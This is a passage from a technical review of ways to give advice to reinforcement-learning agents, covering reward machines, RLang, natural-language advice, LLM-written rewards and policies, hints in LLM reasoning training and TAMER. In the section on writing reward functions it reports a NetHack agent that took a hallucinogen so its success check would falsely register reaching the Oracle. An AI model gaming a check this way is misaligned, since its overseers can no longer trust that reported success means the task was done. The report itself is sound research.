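A person normally has to write both the reward machine and the labelling function. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write both. Given a description and a picture of the task, GPT-4o wrote the stages, the code that detects the events, and a short instruction for each stage. A second model criticised the result, and a person could correct it.

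The agent received the machine's rewards in addition to the task's own. If such a machine never returns to an earlier stage, the agent can collect each bonus only once, so it gains nothing by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. At every grid size in DoorKey, the agent with a machine did better than the alternatives, which included an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself. In three harder MiniGrid tasks, it earned nearly the maximum reward, while the others made no progress. These results are averages of only three runs, but the differences were very large.

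The agent also received each stage's instruction as a list of numbers representing its meaning. After training on some tasks, it could solve a new task made up of similar stages without further training.

Code that detects events usually needs access to the simulator's internal state. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to detect events from images. Because the model makes mistakes, the agent tracks the probability that it is in each stage instead of assuming it knows the current one.

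Suppose there is a 5% chance at each step that the agent picks up the key. The vision model reports a key in the agent's hand 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. After one report, the probability that the agent has the key is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

A second report in a row raises this probability to 0.83, assuming the agent doesn't drop the key. If the model reports no key in the next image, the probability falls to 0.06. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in its estimated total reward so far. If reaching this stage is worth 1, the agent gets 0.32 after the first report, then gains another 0.51 if the second report agrees or loses 0.26 if it doesn't. A false report that is corrected in the next image therefore earns the agent only 0.06 in total.

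In three sets of tasks, including robot manipulation, this method succeeded more often than earlier ways of getting rewards from vision-language models. It still needs some correctly labelled examples to estimate how often the model is wrong. Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns the reward machine itself from unreliable event reports. The resulting agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

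### A language for partial knowledge

A reward machine describes the reward, and a partial program describes the policy. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2022), in *RLang*, designed a language that can describe any part of a task, including what actions do. In RLang, a designer could describe the DoorKey door like this:

```
Effect open_door:
    if has_key and facing_door and A == toggle:
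        door_open' -> 1
```

A is the agent's action, and the prime marks a value in the next state. Other declarations recommend actions, forbid them or define goals. An option declaration specifies where a routine can start and when it ends, and the agent can learn the moves in between. Where a program contains no information, RLang returns "unknown", and the agent has to learn that part itself.

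RLang doesn't determine how the agent uses a declaration, so the same policy could be soft advice for one agent and hard advice for another. In a simulated moon landing, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues let a handwritten policy share control with the agent and gradually reduced its influence. The agent learned to outperform the policy and did clearly better than an agent without advice. Some tasks need hardly any learning once the designer has found the right rule. In Mountain Car, always pushing in the direction the car is already moving scored −119 on average, short of the −110 at which the task counts as solved.

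One test of knowledge about effects used a 6 by 6 grid with lava, where each move failed a third of the time. The RLang program described the rewards and the usual result of each move but left out the failures. The agent calculated its starting Q-values from the program and then learned as usual. Although the program was incomplete, the agent earned high rewards much earlier than one without it. However, the informed agent took random actions only 1% of the time, compared with 10% for the other. Random moves are risky next to lava, so some of the gain may have come from this difference.

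Language models can also write these programs, as one did for Kadkol and Wong. *InnateCoder* (2025) extracts options from programs written by a language model and uses them to help search for a complete program that plays a strategy game or controls a simulated robot.

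## Can advice be given in ordinary language?

People need to know the notation to write a partial program, a temporal-logic formula or an RLang declaration, but many who could give useful advice, such as football coaches, know only ordinary language. Before an agent can use a coach's sentence, a program has to work out when the advice applies and which action it favours. The designer must then decide how much weight to give the advice relative to the agent's own experience. The Mario Bros. agent accepted only simple sentences that linked an object to an action, which kept the advice easy to interpret.

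### From English sentences to football rules

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues worked on both steps in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), using KeepAway with three players against two in a 20-metre square. The player with the ball chose whether to hold it or pass.

The translator turned English into CLang, a formal language for coaching simulated football teams. It replaced one phrase at a time. Take the sentence "If player 4 has the ball, player 4 should pass to player 7":

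1. "Player 4 has the ball" becomes the condition `(bowner our {4})`.
2. "Pass to player 7" becomes the action `(pass {7})`.
3. "Player 4 should", followed by an action, becomes the instruction `(do our {4} (pass {7}))`.
4. "If", followed by a condition and an instruction, becomes a complete rule.

A program learned these replacements from 500 CLang statements paired with English versions. On sentences it hadn't seen, it translated about a third perfectly and most of the others mostly correctly.

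For the second step, a separate advice unit checked each rule against the current situation. If a rule applied, the unit added 2 to the value of an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2 from the value of one it advised against. The advice works like a warm start, since it shifts the agent's early choices but learning can override it. Suppose the agent's learned values are 8 for holding and 9 for passing. Advice to hold raises the value of holding to 10, so the player holds. If holding turns out to be worth only 8.5, the updates lower its learned value to 6.5, and the player passes again.

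Kuhlmann and colleagues tested four rules, which they describe as first thoughts after watching the players:

- hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres;
- pass to a team-mate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there;
- pass to a team-mate if no opponent is in the way;
- don't pass along the edge of the field.

Over five runs each, the first two rules led to consistently longer possession, the third helped less, and the fourth made no consistent difference. To the researchers' surprise, the players didn't learn any faster. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone, though still better than using none. The rules may have cancelled each other out. If no opponent is near and a passing lane is open, holding and passing both gain 2, so the advice favours neither.

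The experiments tested translation and advice separately, so they don't show how much a mistranslated rule would have hurt performance. The players could also see in all directions, so the advice unit always identified the situation correctly.

### Agents that read manuals

A coach's sentence usually has a clear condition and action, but a game manual mixes advice with background. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes an agent that used the official manual of Civilization II, an empire-building strategy game. One passage in the manual recommends founding cities on grassland or plains beside a river.

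The agent had to learn what the manual's sentences meant by playing the game. In each situation, its neural network picked the sentence it rated most relevant and labelled each word as describing an action, a state or neither. These labels helped it estimate the value of each possible action. The agent then played many simulated games from that point and used the scores to adjust the whole network, including the parts that read the manual. It learned, for example, to connect grassland in the game with the words "city" and "build".

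The agent with the manual won 53.7% of games against the built-in opponent within 100 steps, while the best version without text won 26.1%. But an agent given the manual with its words in random order won 40.3%, so about half of the gain came from the larger network rather than the manual's meaning. In full-length games, the agent with the manual won 65.4% and the best version without text won 31.5%.

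The manual helped mainly at the start, probably because it was written for beginners. An agent that stopped using it after 50 steps did just as well as one that used it for all 100.

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used Atari manuals to give an agent extra rewards. One language model extracted relevant passages, and a second answered questions such as whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. Whenever the agent touched the object, it received a reward of 5 if the answer was "yes" and a penalty of 5 if it was "no".

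The researchers made three games harder by withholding the score until the end. With the manual, a strong agent called Agent57 improved from 708 to 1,000 points in Ms. Pac-Man, from 2 to 38 in Breakout and from −23 to 0 in Tennis. When the agents received their usual frequent rewards, the manual didn't raise their final scores.

In those three games, the program took the objects' positions from the simulator's memory. In a skiing game, it had to find them on the screen, and it sometimes merged the skier with a tree, so the agent got no penalty for the collision. Correct advice is of little use if the program can't tell when it applies. The rewards also aren't potential-based, so an agent could in principle keep collecting reward by touching a "good" object repeatedly.

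### When a language model becomes the adviser

These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Their designers had to build or train a translator for each kind of text. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), for example, used neural machine translation to produce action advice for unfamiliar states. A modern language model can interpret the sentence without such training. It can also supply the advice itself, because its training text included a great deal about keys, doors and games, so a person may only need to describe the task.

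The model can write its advice in several forms. In DoorKey, they might look like this:

| What the model writes | Example | When the model has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of an action | "Turn left now" | Every few steps |
| An exploration goal | "Find the key" | Whenever the goal may change, unless it writes code that picks the goals |
| A reward function | Code that gives 0.3 for picking up the key | Before each full round of training |
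| An advice program | Code that chooses an action for every view of the room | Before training, plus corrections |

### Suggesting the next action

In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) prompted the language model Llama 3 70B to suggest an action every five steps. Each prompt contained a text map of the room, the agent's last five actions and the instruction, such as "go to the purple key". The suggestion became an extra input to the agent's policy network. The agent received no reward for following suggestions, so it had to learn from the task's reward when they were worth following.

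The tests used BabyAI, a set of grid rooms with written instructions. In the hardest of three tasks, the agent with suggestions succeeded in 29.5% of episodes after training, compared with 17.2% for an agent without suggestions and 42.1% for one with suggestions from a perfect planner. In the easiest task, the suggestions cut the training needed for a 50% success rate from 1.08 million steps to 120,000.

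The gain in the hardest task is less certain than it looks, partly because Llama had read the instruction and the agent without suggestions hadn't. When both agents also received the instruction, the success rates were 20.4% and 15.9%. The advised agent reached only 18.9% when it had no instruction and received a suggestion every ten steps instead of five.

Suggestions from a language model can give an agent a large head start without changing its final performance. In a simulated cyber-defence task from *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), the advised agent began with an average reward of about 55, against 25 for the baseline. It reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, but both agents eventually performed equally well. How the agent used the advice also mattered. Agents that sampled from the language model's probabilities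 for all the actions averaged 68 after the advice stopped, while those that received a single recommended action averaged 59.

### Choosing what to explore

An agent given a goal still chooses its own moves. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests such goals in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. To collect a diamond, the player must first gather wood, build a table and make a series of better tools.

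The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a function that takes the current situation as input and returns a few weighted goals. The function could run at every step without querying the model again, and a language model revised the weights every 2 million steps. A second model listed the actions that suited each goal, and the program masked all other actions. The mask had no effect at first, became strict 40% of the way through training and then loosened until it disappeared.

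After 5 million steps, the agent scored 33.8% on a measure that combines the success rates for all 22 achievements. An agent without a language model scored 24.8%, and ELLM, an earlier method that queries the model for goals during training, scored 28.4%. Only the new agent found a diamond. In a longer experiment, the same method scored 43.9%, a version with no mask scored 40.0%, and a version whose mask never loosened scored 38.5%, even though the strict mask had helped early on.

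These comparisons count steps in the game, not time. The agent without a language model ran 13,530 steps per second, the new method 1,850 and ELLM 90. At those speeds, 5 million steps take about 6 minutes, 45 minutes and 15 hours respectively. In the 45 minutes that the new method needed, the agent without a language model could have played 37 million steps. The new method's advantage is therefore clearest where steps are hard to collect, as they are for a real robot.

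### Writing the reward function

The best-known system for writing rewards is Eureka, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023. It gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each one, then gives GPT-4 statistics from the training so that it can write better reward functions. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

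That is a stronger baseline than an agent without advice, but the search takes a lot of compute because, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out, every round requires full training runs. Some of these runs are wasted. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that Eureka often produces the same reward function twice under different variable names. The system also needs a score to decide which trained agent is best, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that this score isn't made from scratch.

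Statistics may not show what went wrong either. If a robot earns points for keeping its hand near a cup, a high average score could mean that the robot is about to lift the cup or is just leaning on it. *RDA* (2026) therefore has a vision-language model watch the robot's attempts before it rewrites the reward.

A better reward can also expose a flaw in the task itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to take a hallucinogen that made something next to the agent look like the Oracle, and the program that checked the task counted this as success. Earlier agents had never found this trick, possibly because they explored less of the game.

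### Writing the whole program

Kadkol and Wong trained an agent with the programs that Claude wrote. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, left out the learning agent. They gave each environment's source code to Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a complete policy, tested it and revised it. Across tasks that included MiniGrid, robot control and team combat in StarCraft, the resulting policies matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning with far less experience.

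For some of the tasks that researchers use to test advice, the adviser no longer needs the agent. This method depends on source code that specifies what every action does and what earns a reward. No such code exists for a real kitchen, so a robot working there still has to learn some of this by trial and error.

### When the model gets it wrong

Jain and Grossmann checked 30 of Llama's suggestions by hand. Llama had read the map correctly in 76% of cases, and 73% of the suggestions were the best possible action. With so few examples, the true rate of best suggestions could be from about 55% to 86%. If it is 73% and the errors are independent, five suggestions in a row will all be right only 21% of the time. An agent that had to follow the advice would often choose a worse action, which is a good reason to let it ignore the advice.

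Advice programs have a different weakness. Kadkol and Wong found that some of theirs alternated between the same few actions or walked in circles. A program without memory can easily get stuck this way. Suppose one rule turns the agent left whenever the key is on its left, and another turns it right whenever no key is in view. If the left turn moves the key out of view, the agent will turn back and forth forever. Kadkol and Wong say their method takes effectively no human effort, but they had to watch each program and describe its failures to Claude. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six.

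A model might also invent a rule, such as that the agent must drop the key before the door will open. Jain and Grossmann didn't count invented rules separately, so their check doesn't show how common they are. An agent could learn to ignore such a rule if it came as a suggestion, but a strict mask based on it could make the door impossible to open.

One way to limit the damage is to give uncertain advice less weight. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a language model first trained on a route-planning program's answers. This requires a planner that can already solve the training tasks, so the method is most useful if the advice carries over to tasks the planner can't handle.

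### What the answers cost

A training run of 5 million steps needs a million suggestions, one every five steps. Jain and Grossmann consider this the main limitation of their method.

An obvious way to query the language model less often is to reuse its answers. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model identifies critical moments in the agent's past behaviour and corrects the action where necessary. The agent looks up these corrections in a table whenever it meets the same state again. Stored advice can become outdated as the agent improves, so the cyber-defence system in *Ask the Expert* (2026) deletes old entries after a fixed number of training batches.

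*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead addresses whether another answer is worth requesting. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide. An agent in an unfamiliar corridor may be unsure how valuable each action is, but if every plausible estimate favours walking forward, an answer won't change what it does. Even in a familiar state, though, a small change in the estimates may reverse its choice.

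### Has the model seen the game before?

MiniGrid, BabyAI, Crafter and NetHack are all public, so a language model's training data may include their code, documentation and solutions. Qi and colleagues' prompt named Crafter, the game that Craftax-Classic reproduces, so part of the gain may come from what the model had memorized about playing it. That is fine for someone who wants an agent to play Crafter, but it makes the result a poor guide to how useful the model's advice would be on an unfamiliar task.

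Withholding information from the model doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues compared programs that Codex wrote with and without access to the source code, but a model that has memorized facts about a public game still has that information when the code is withheld. Branavan's agent gives clearer evidence because it started with almost no information about what the manual's words meant in the game, and the comparison with the scrambled manual showed how much the text contributed.

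The clearest evidence that memorisation can distort such results comes from mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that the Qwen2.5 models had memorised well-known test problems. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which training with correct rewards produced lasting gains but training with random or incorrect rewards did not.

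Researchers could test advice for games in a similar way, by changing the rules as well as the names. In a version of DoorKey where the key locks the door and a lever opens it, a model that relied on memory rather than the description would send the agent to the key instead of the lever.

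## How are hints used when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model can be the agent as well as the adviser. When researchers use reinforcement learning to train one to solve maths problems, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This reward is as sparse as the one in DoorKey, and a single attempt can be thousands of tokens long.

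### When every attempt fails

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value function. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation. The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the others 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

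If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model was trained on 200 programming problems, 83% of its attempts earned no reward. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used maths collection, even with 32 attempts at each.

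More exploration doesn't solve this. When Qu and colleagues rewarded the model for being less predictable, its output became increasingly random, but it solved hardly any more problems. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better credit assignment on a graph-search task. None of these helped a model that never succeeded at the start, but adding easier examples did. In maths, however, Qu and colleagues found that the model improved quickly on easy problems and that this held back its progress on hard ones. The difference may lie in how closely the problems were related, since in a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem did more harm than a similar one.

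### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues instead put the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt and told the model to continue from there. They chose the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. The training mixture included the hard problems in equal parts with and without these openings. They updated the model only on the text it wrote itself.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct, first after training without partial solutions and then after training with them. The model received no hints during testing. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions.

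| Training problems | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 → 15.5 | 49.6 → 53.1 | 31.0 → 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 → 14.3 | 57.2 → 58.8 | 37.2 → 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 → 14.0 | 61.9 → 62.0 | 37.0 → 40.5 |

The hints mainly helped by keeping the easy problems from interfering with learning on the hard ones, but much of that gain was limited to the training problems. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, the hints made almost no difference on AIME and a moderate difference on the harder HMMT.

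The model also gets better at solving problems without the hint, even though it never learns to write the opening it was given. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that these models often go back over earlier steps to check them, restating the ideas from the opening in their own words, which the update then reinforces. To test this, they told another model not to repeat or refer to the opening. As the explanation predicts, it solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it.

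Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reuse your FLOPs* that a model got better at solving problems unaided even when every training problem came with the opening of a solution. This is possible because a network shares its weights between states, and it would be impossible with a table of Q-values. The openings came from the model's own rare successes, found by sampling many attempts, so the hints needed no outside expert. The full method also trained on the problems without openings. On hard problems, it reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with half the computation. That alternative imitated the successful attempts first and then used ordinary reinforcement learning.

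### Measuring dependence on the hint

A hint can also be a remark about the problem. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy that the model might have found on its own, while "x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3)" gives it the factorization. A model that always gets the second kind of hint may learn to use hints instead of learning to factor.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this dependence. For a correct attempt τ at question q with hint h, they define hint reliance as

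ρ = log P(τ | q, h) − log P(τ | q),

where P is the probability that the model writes τ. If the attempt is equally likely with and without the hint, ρ is 0. If the hint makes it ten times as likely, ρ is about 2.3.

Let p_h be the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it. The average of ρ over correct hinted attempts equals log(p_h/p) plus a term that measures how differently the model solves the problem when it has the hint. That term is never negative, so

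p ≥ p_h × e^−ρ.

With a hinted success rate of 50% and an average ρ of 2.3, the model must already solve the problem at least 5% of the time without the hint. By the same formula, a hint that raises success from 1% to 50% has an average ρ of at least log 50, or about 3.9, so some reliance on the hint is unavoidable on hard problems. The bound applies to the model before the update, so it doesn't guarantee that training on the attempt will help.

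Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write the hints. Whenever all eight attempts at a question failed, it read one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, then wrote four hints. It received a penalty for hints that gave away the answer. For other hints, its reward was higher if they led to a mixture of successes and failures, and lower if reliance was high. The researchers divided ρ by the length of the attempt here, so the bound supports this reward only loosely. Without the penalty for reliance, the model being trained to answer the questions depended more and more on hints as training went on. With the penalty, reliance stayed low and the hints became shorter and more general.

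The trained model then took six maths tests without hints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 37.8% before training, 41.1% after ordinary GRPO, 42.7% with hints and 44.2% with hints and the penalty. The methods ranked in the same order for a smaller Llama model. But each training step took 2.6 times as long as ordinary GRPO for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama, and the models were trained for the same number of steps with every method.

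There are two ways to withdraw a hint. Xia and colleagues left it in the prompt during the update and relied on the skill carrying over to prompts without it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same, with hints that have several levels of detail and appear only when a group of attempts gives no signal. *Beacon* (2026) instead keeps the hinted attempt but deletes the hint from the prompt before the update. This trains the model directly for the situation it will face in the test. However, the model then learns from text it would rarely have written by itself, which is the same problem that policy-gradient agents had with advised actions.

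Hints can also be wrong. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which the hints were always wrong for three of eight types of difficult decision. Ordinary GRPO solved none of the hard problems in the test, while the guided method solved 99.5% of them without hints. The guided method accepted only about seven guided attempts per run, all of which had passed the check. Each success was unusually valuable because the same few decisions recurred in many problems. In real maths problems, a check of the final answer can accept a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

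### Mixing in a stronger model's solutions

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that adds a complete solution to the group. Seven of the eight attempts come from the model and one comes from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. If all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the borrowed solution has an advantage of 7/8 and the model imitates it. If all seven succeed, every advantage is 0 and the imitation stops.

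A model that learns this way tends to learn the parts of the solution that it was already likely to produce. For a token with probability p, the push towards it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but only 0.01 for p = 0.01. Yan and colleagues therefore multiply the push by 0.1/(p + 0.1)², which changes these two values to about 0.07 and 0.08. Without this correction, the early gains faded until the model was no better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

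With the correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1% on six maths tests, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a set of hard problems, LUFFY's rewards rose steadily, while those of an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B agent fell to zero.

Yan and colleagues also reported that LUFFY beat a simpler method, which first trains the model to imitate the borrowed solutions and then uses reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced this result to software bugs. One bug dropped most of the examples in each batch during the imitation stage. With the bugs fixed, the simpler method scored 57.0%, compared with the 48.2% Yan and colleagues had measured. Imitation alone scored 52.2%. The bugs did not affect LUFFY's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, but several later papers used the same faulty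 baseline.

Imitation can also make a model much worse. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to copy full human solutions, its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are usually terse and skip steps, whereas Limozin and colleagues had about 46,000 long solutions written by another language model. So imitation followed by reinforcement learning seems better when there are plenty of solutions in a suitable style. When there are only human solutions to a few hard problems, it seems safer to use the openings of those solutions as hints.

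### Learning from written criticism

A written comment can explain what the model did wrong, which a reward of 0 can't. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) studied questions that a model kept failing. Step-by-step criticism led to a correct revision for 55% of them, compared with only 7% when the model was just told that its solution was incorrect.

The model also has to succeed without receiving criticism. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model make a first attempt, read a criticism and write a second attempt. They then train it to produce the second attempt from the original question alone. The advantage is the second attempt's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct and criticism makes all eight second attempts correct, each second attempt has an advantage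 of 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts instead would make every advantage 0.

Their other method trains the model to predict the criticism itself, which gives it something to learn from every failed attempt. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the critic was the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct, without any criticism:

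| Task | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Learn the revision | Predict the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The fourth column shows the risk that a model will come to depend on criticism. Rewarding both attempts taught the model to use criticism, but its first attempts were usually no better than after ordinary GRPO, though Binary Matrix was a striking exception. The new methods gained far more on puzzles than on maths. Some of their advantage probably comes from the critic, a larger and more capable model that ordinary GRPO did not have. But learning from revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the criticism with the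 word "correct" or "incorrect", so the content of the comments also mattered.

### A value function that sees the answer

The methods described above give the hint to the model that is learning. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives it only to a value function, a separate network that predicts from the text so far whether the attempt will succeed. The advantage of each token is the final reward minus this prediction. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whereas a value function can distinguish a promising step from a mistake. It does this better if it can compare the text with a reference answer.

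The prediction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, so the answer need not leak. Suppose the model chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and A always leads to success and B to failure. If the prediction is b, the push towards A is 0.5(1 − b) when the model chooses A and 0.5b when it chooses B. The average is 0.25 for any b. With b = 0, the push is 0.5 half of the time and 0 otherwise. With b = 0.5, the push is 0.25 every time, so the model needs fewer attempts to learn the same thing.

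This works only if the extra information doesn't depend on the token that the model is about to choose. The value function can use a fixed reference answer or other attempts at the same problem, but not the current attempt's later text or reward. If it were given that reward, it would predict 1 after A and 0 after B, and every advantage would be 0. Criticism of the finished attempt also depends on the chosen token, so this method can't use it and therefore can't replace Song's.

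Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task. They gave the value function the correct answer in a collection of reasoning puzzles, the solved grid in Sudoku, and three other attempts with their rewards in a task about predicting what programs do. In every comparison, the model earned more reward when the value function had this extra information than with an ordinary value function or, where they tested it, the group average. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary value function must solve much of the puzzle to evaluate a single move.

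These figures are rewards during training, from two or three runs each. Both kinds of value function used the same hardware, so comparing them is a fair test of the gain from seeing the answer, but GRPO used less hardware. The method also can't help when every attempt fails, because an accurate value function then predicts 0 and the advantages are again 0.

### Do the gains last without hints?

Apart from the Sudoku and puzzle rewards, most of these scores come from tests without hints, so the gains remain when the hints are removed. New problems are a stricter test than the training problems, because a model could have memorised parts of the solutions it was given in training.

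Longer training doesn't necessarily erase the gains either. Success on the hard problems kept rising when Qu and colleagues trained with partial solutions, but levelled off when they mixed in easy problems instead. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that keeps adjusting how much of a solution's opening the model is given, so that it succeeds about half of the time. For the same total computation, ordinary GRPO levelled off once it had used up the problems it could partly solve, while the model trained with adjusted openings kept improving on new problems given without openings. An unaided robot can often catch up with an advised one because it eventually finds some reward, but a language model that never solves a problem may have no way to catch up.

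However, the evidence comes from fairly short training runs. Yan et al., Xia et al. and Venkatraman et al. ran their main experiments for about 500 to 800 updates. Xia et al. also reported results for the best of the versions they saved every 50 updates, which would hide any decline towards the end of training.

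## Which way of giving advice works best, and what if it is wrong?

Most experiments so far compare one kind of advice with no advice, and their tasks, learning algorithms and knowledge all differ, so they can't show which method is best. A fairer test gives the same knowledge to the same agent in several ways. Kadkol and Wong did this with one advice program and found that, when they damaged a sub-skill, copying the program's actions was much more fragile than learning its state values. Other researchers have made broader comparisons, one using a person's approval and the other using a list of facts about keys and doors.

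### Learning what a trainer approves of

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training agents with a person's approval and disapproval. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these signals the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval and ignores the task's own reward.

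Ĥ, the agent's prediction of the trainer's feedback, is more like a Q-value than a reward, because the trainer already takes later results into account. In Mountain Car, for example, a trainer may approve when the car rolls backwards, knowing that the car needs a run-up. The agent therefore doesn't have to add up future approval. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

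The agent also has to work out which action a signal refers to. In Mountain Car it acts about every 0.15 seconds, faster than a person can react. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

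Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. Knox and Stone's Sarsa agent cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. The best programs in the literature eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

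In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, the TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa agent for the first five episodes and about equally well afterwards. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of Sarsa, but those with the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

### Eight ways to use the same approval

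Approval therefore gave a fast start but a limited final performance, while the task's reward gave the opposite. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of combining the two. They took two finished approval models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19, and used each to help a Sarsa agent learn Mountain Car over 500 episodes. The table compares the total reward with that of Sarsa alone:

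| How the agent used the predicted approval | Result |
|---|---|
| Added it to the Q-values when choosing an action, with a shrinking weight | Best with both models |
| Let the approval model choose the action, with a shrinking probability | Second best |
| Added it to the task's reward, with a shrinking weight | Better |
| Added it to the Q-values for both choosing and updating, with a fixed weight | Better |
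| Used it to set the starting Q-values | Not consistently better |
| Turned the highest approval in each state into a shaping potential | Little effect |
| Added "do what the model prefers" as an extra action | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
| Gave it to the Q-function as an extra input | Worse |

These results are for pessimistic starting values, which worked better with advice both here and in Torrey and Taylor's experiments. Most of the successful combinations also ended up performing better than Sarsa did with twice as much training, so the approval improved final performance as well as saving time.

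Knox and Stone suggest that the potential had little effect because approval mainly ranks the actions within a state. If the trainer approves equally of every correct move, the highest approval is the same at the bottom of the hill as near the top. The potential then never changes, and the agent gets no reward for progress. The extra input may have failed because it has a single weight for each action, so every adjustment changes the Q-values across large parts of the task.

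The experimenters reported each method's results at the best of the four to six weights they tried. A designer who can't test several weights also needs to know what happens when the weight is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) therefore tested the four successful methods over a range of weights and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart.

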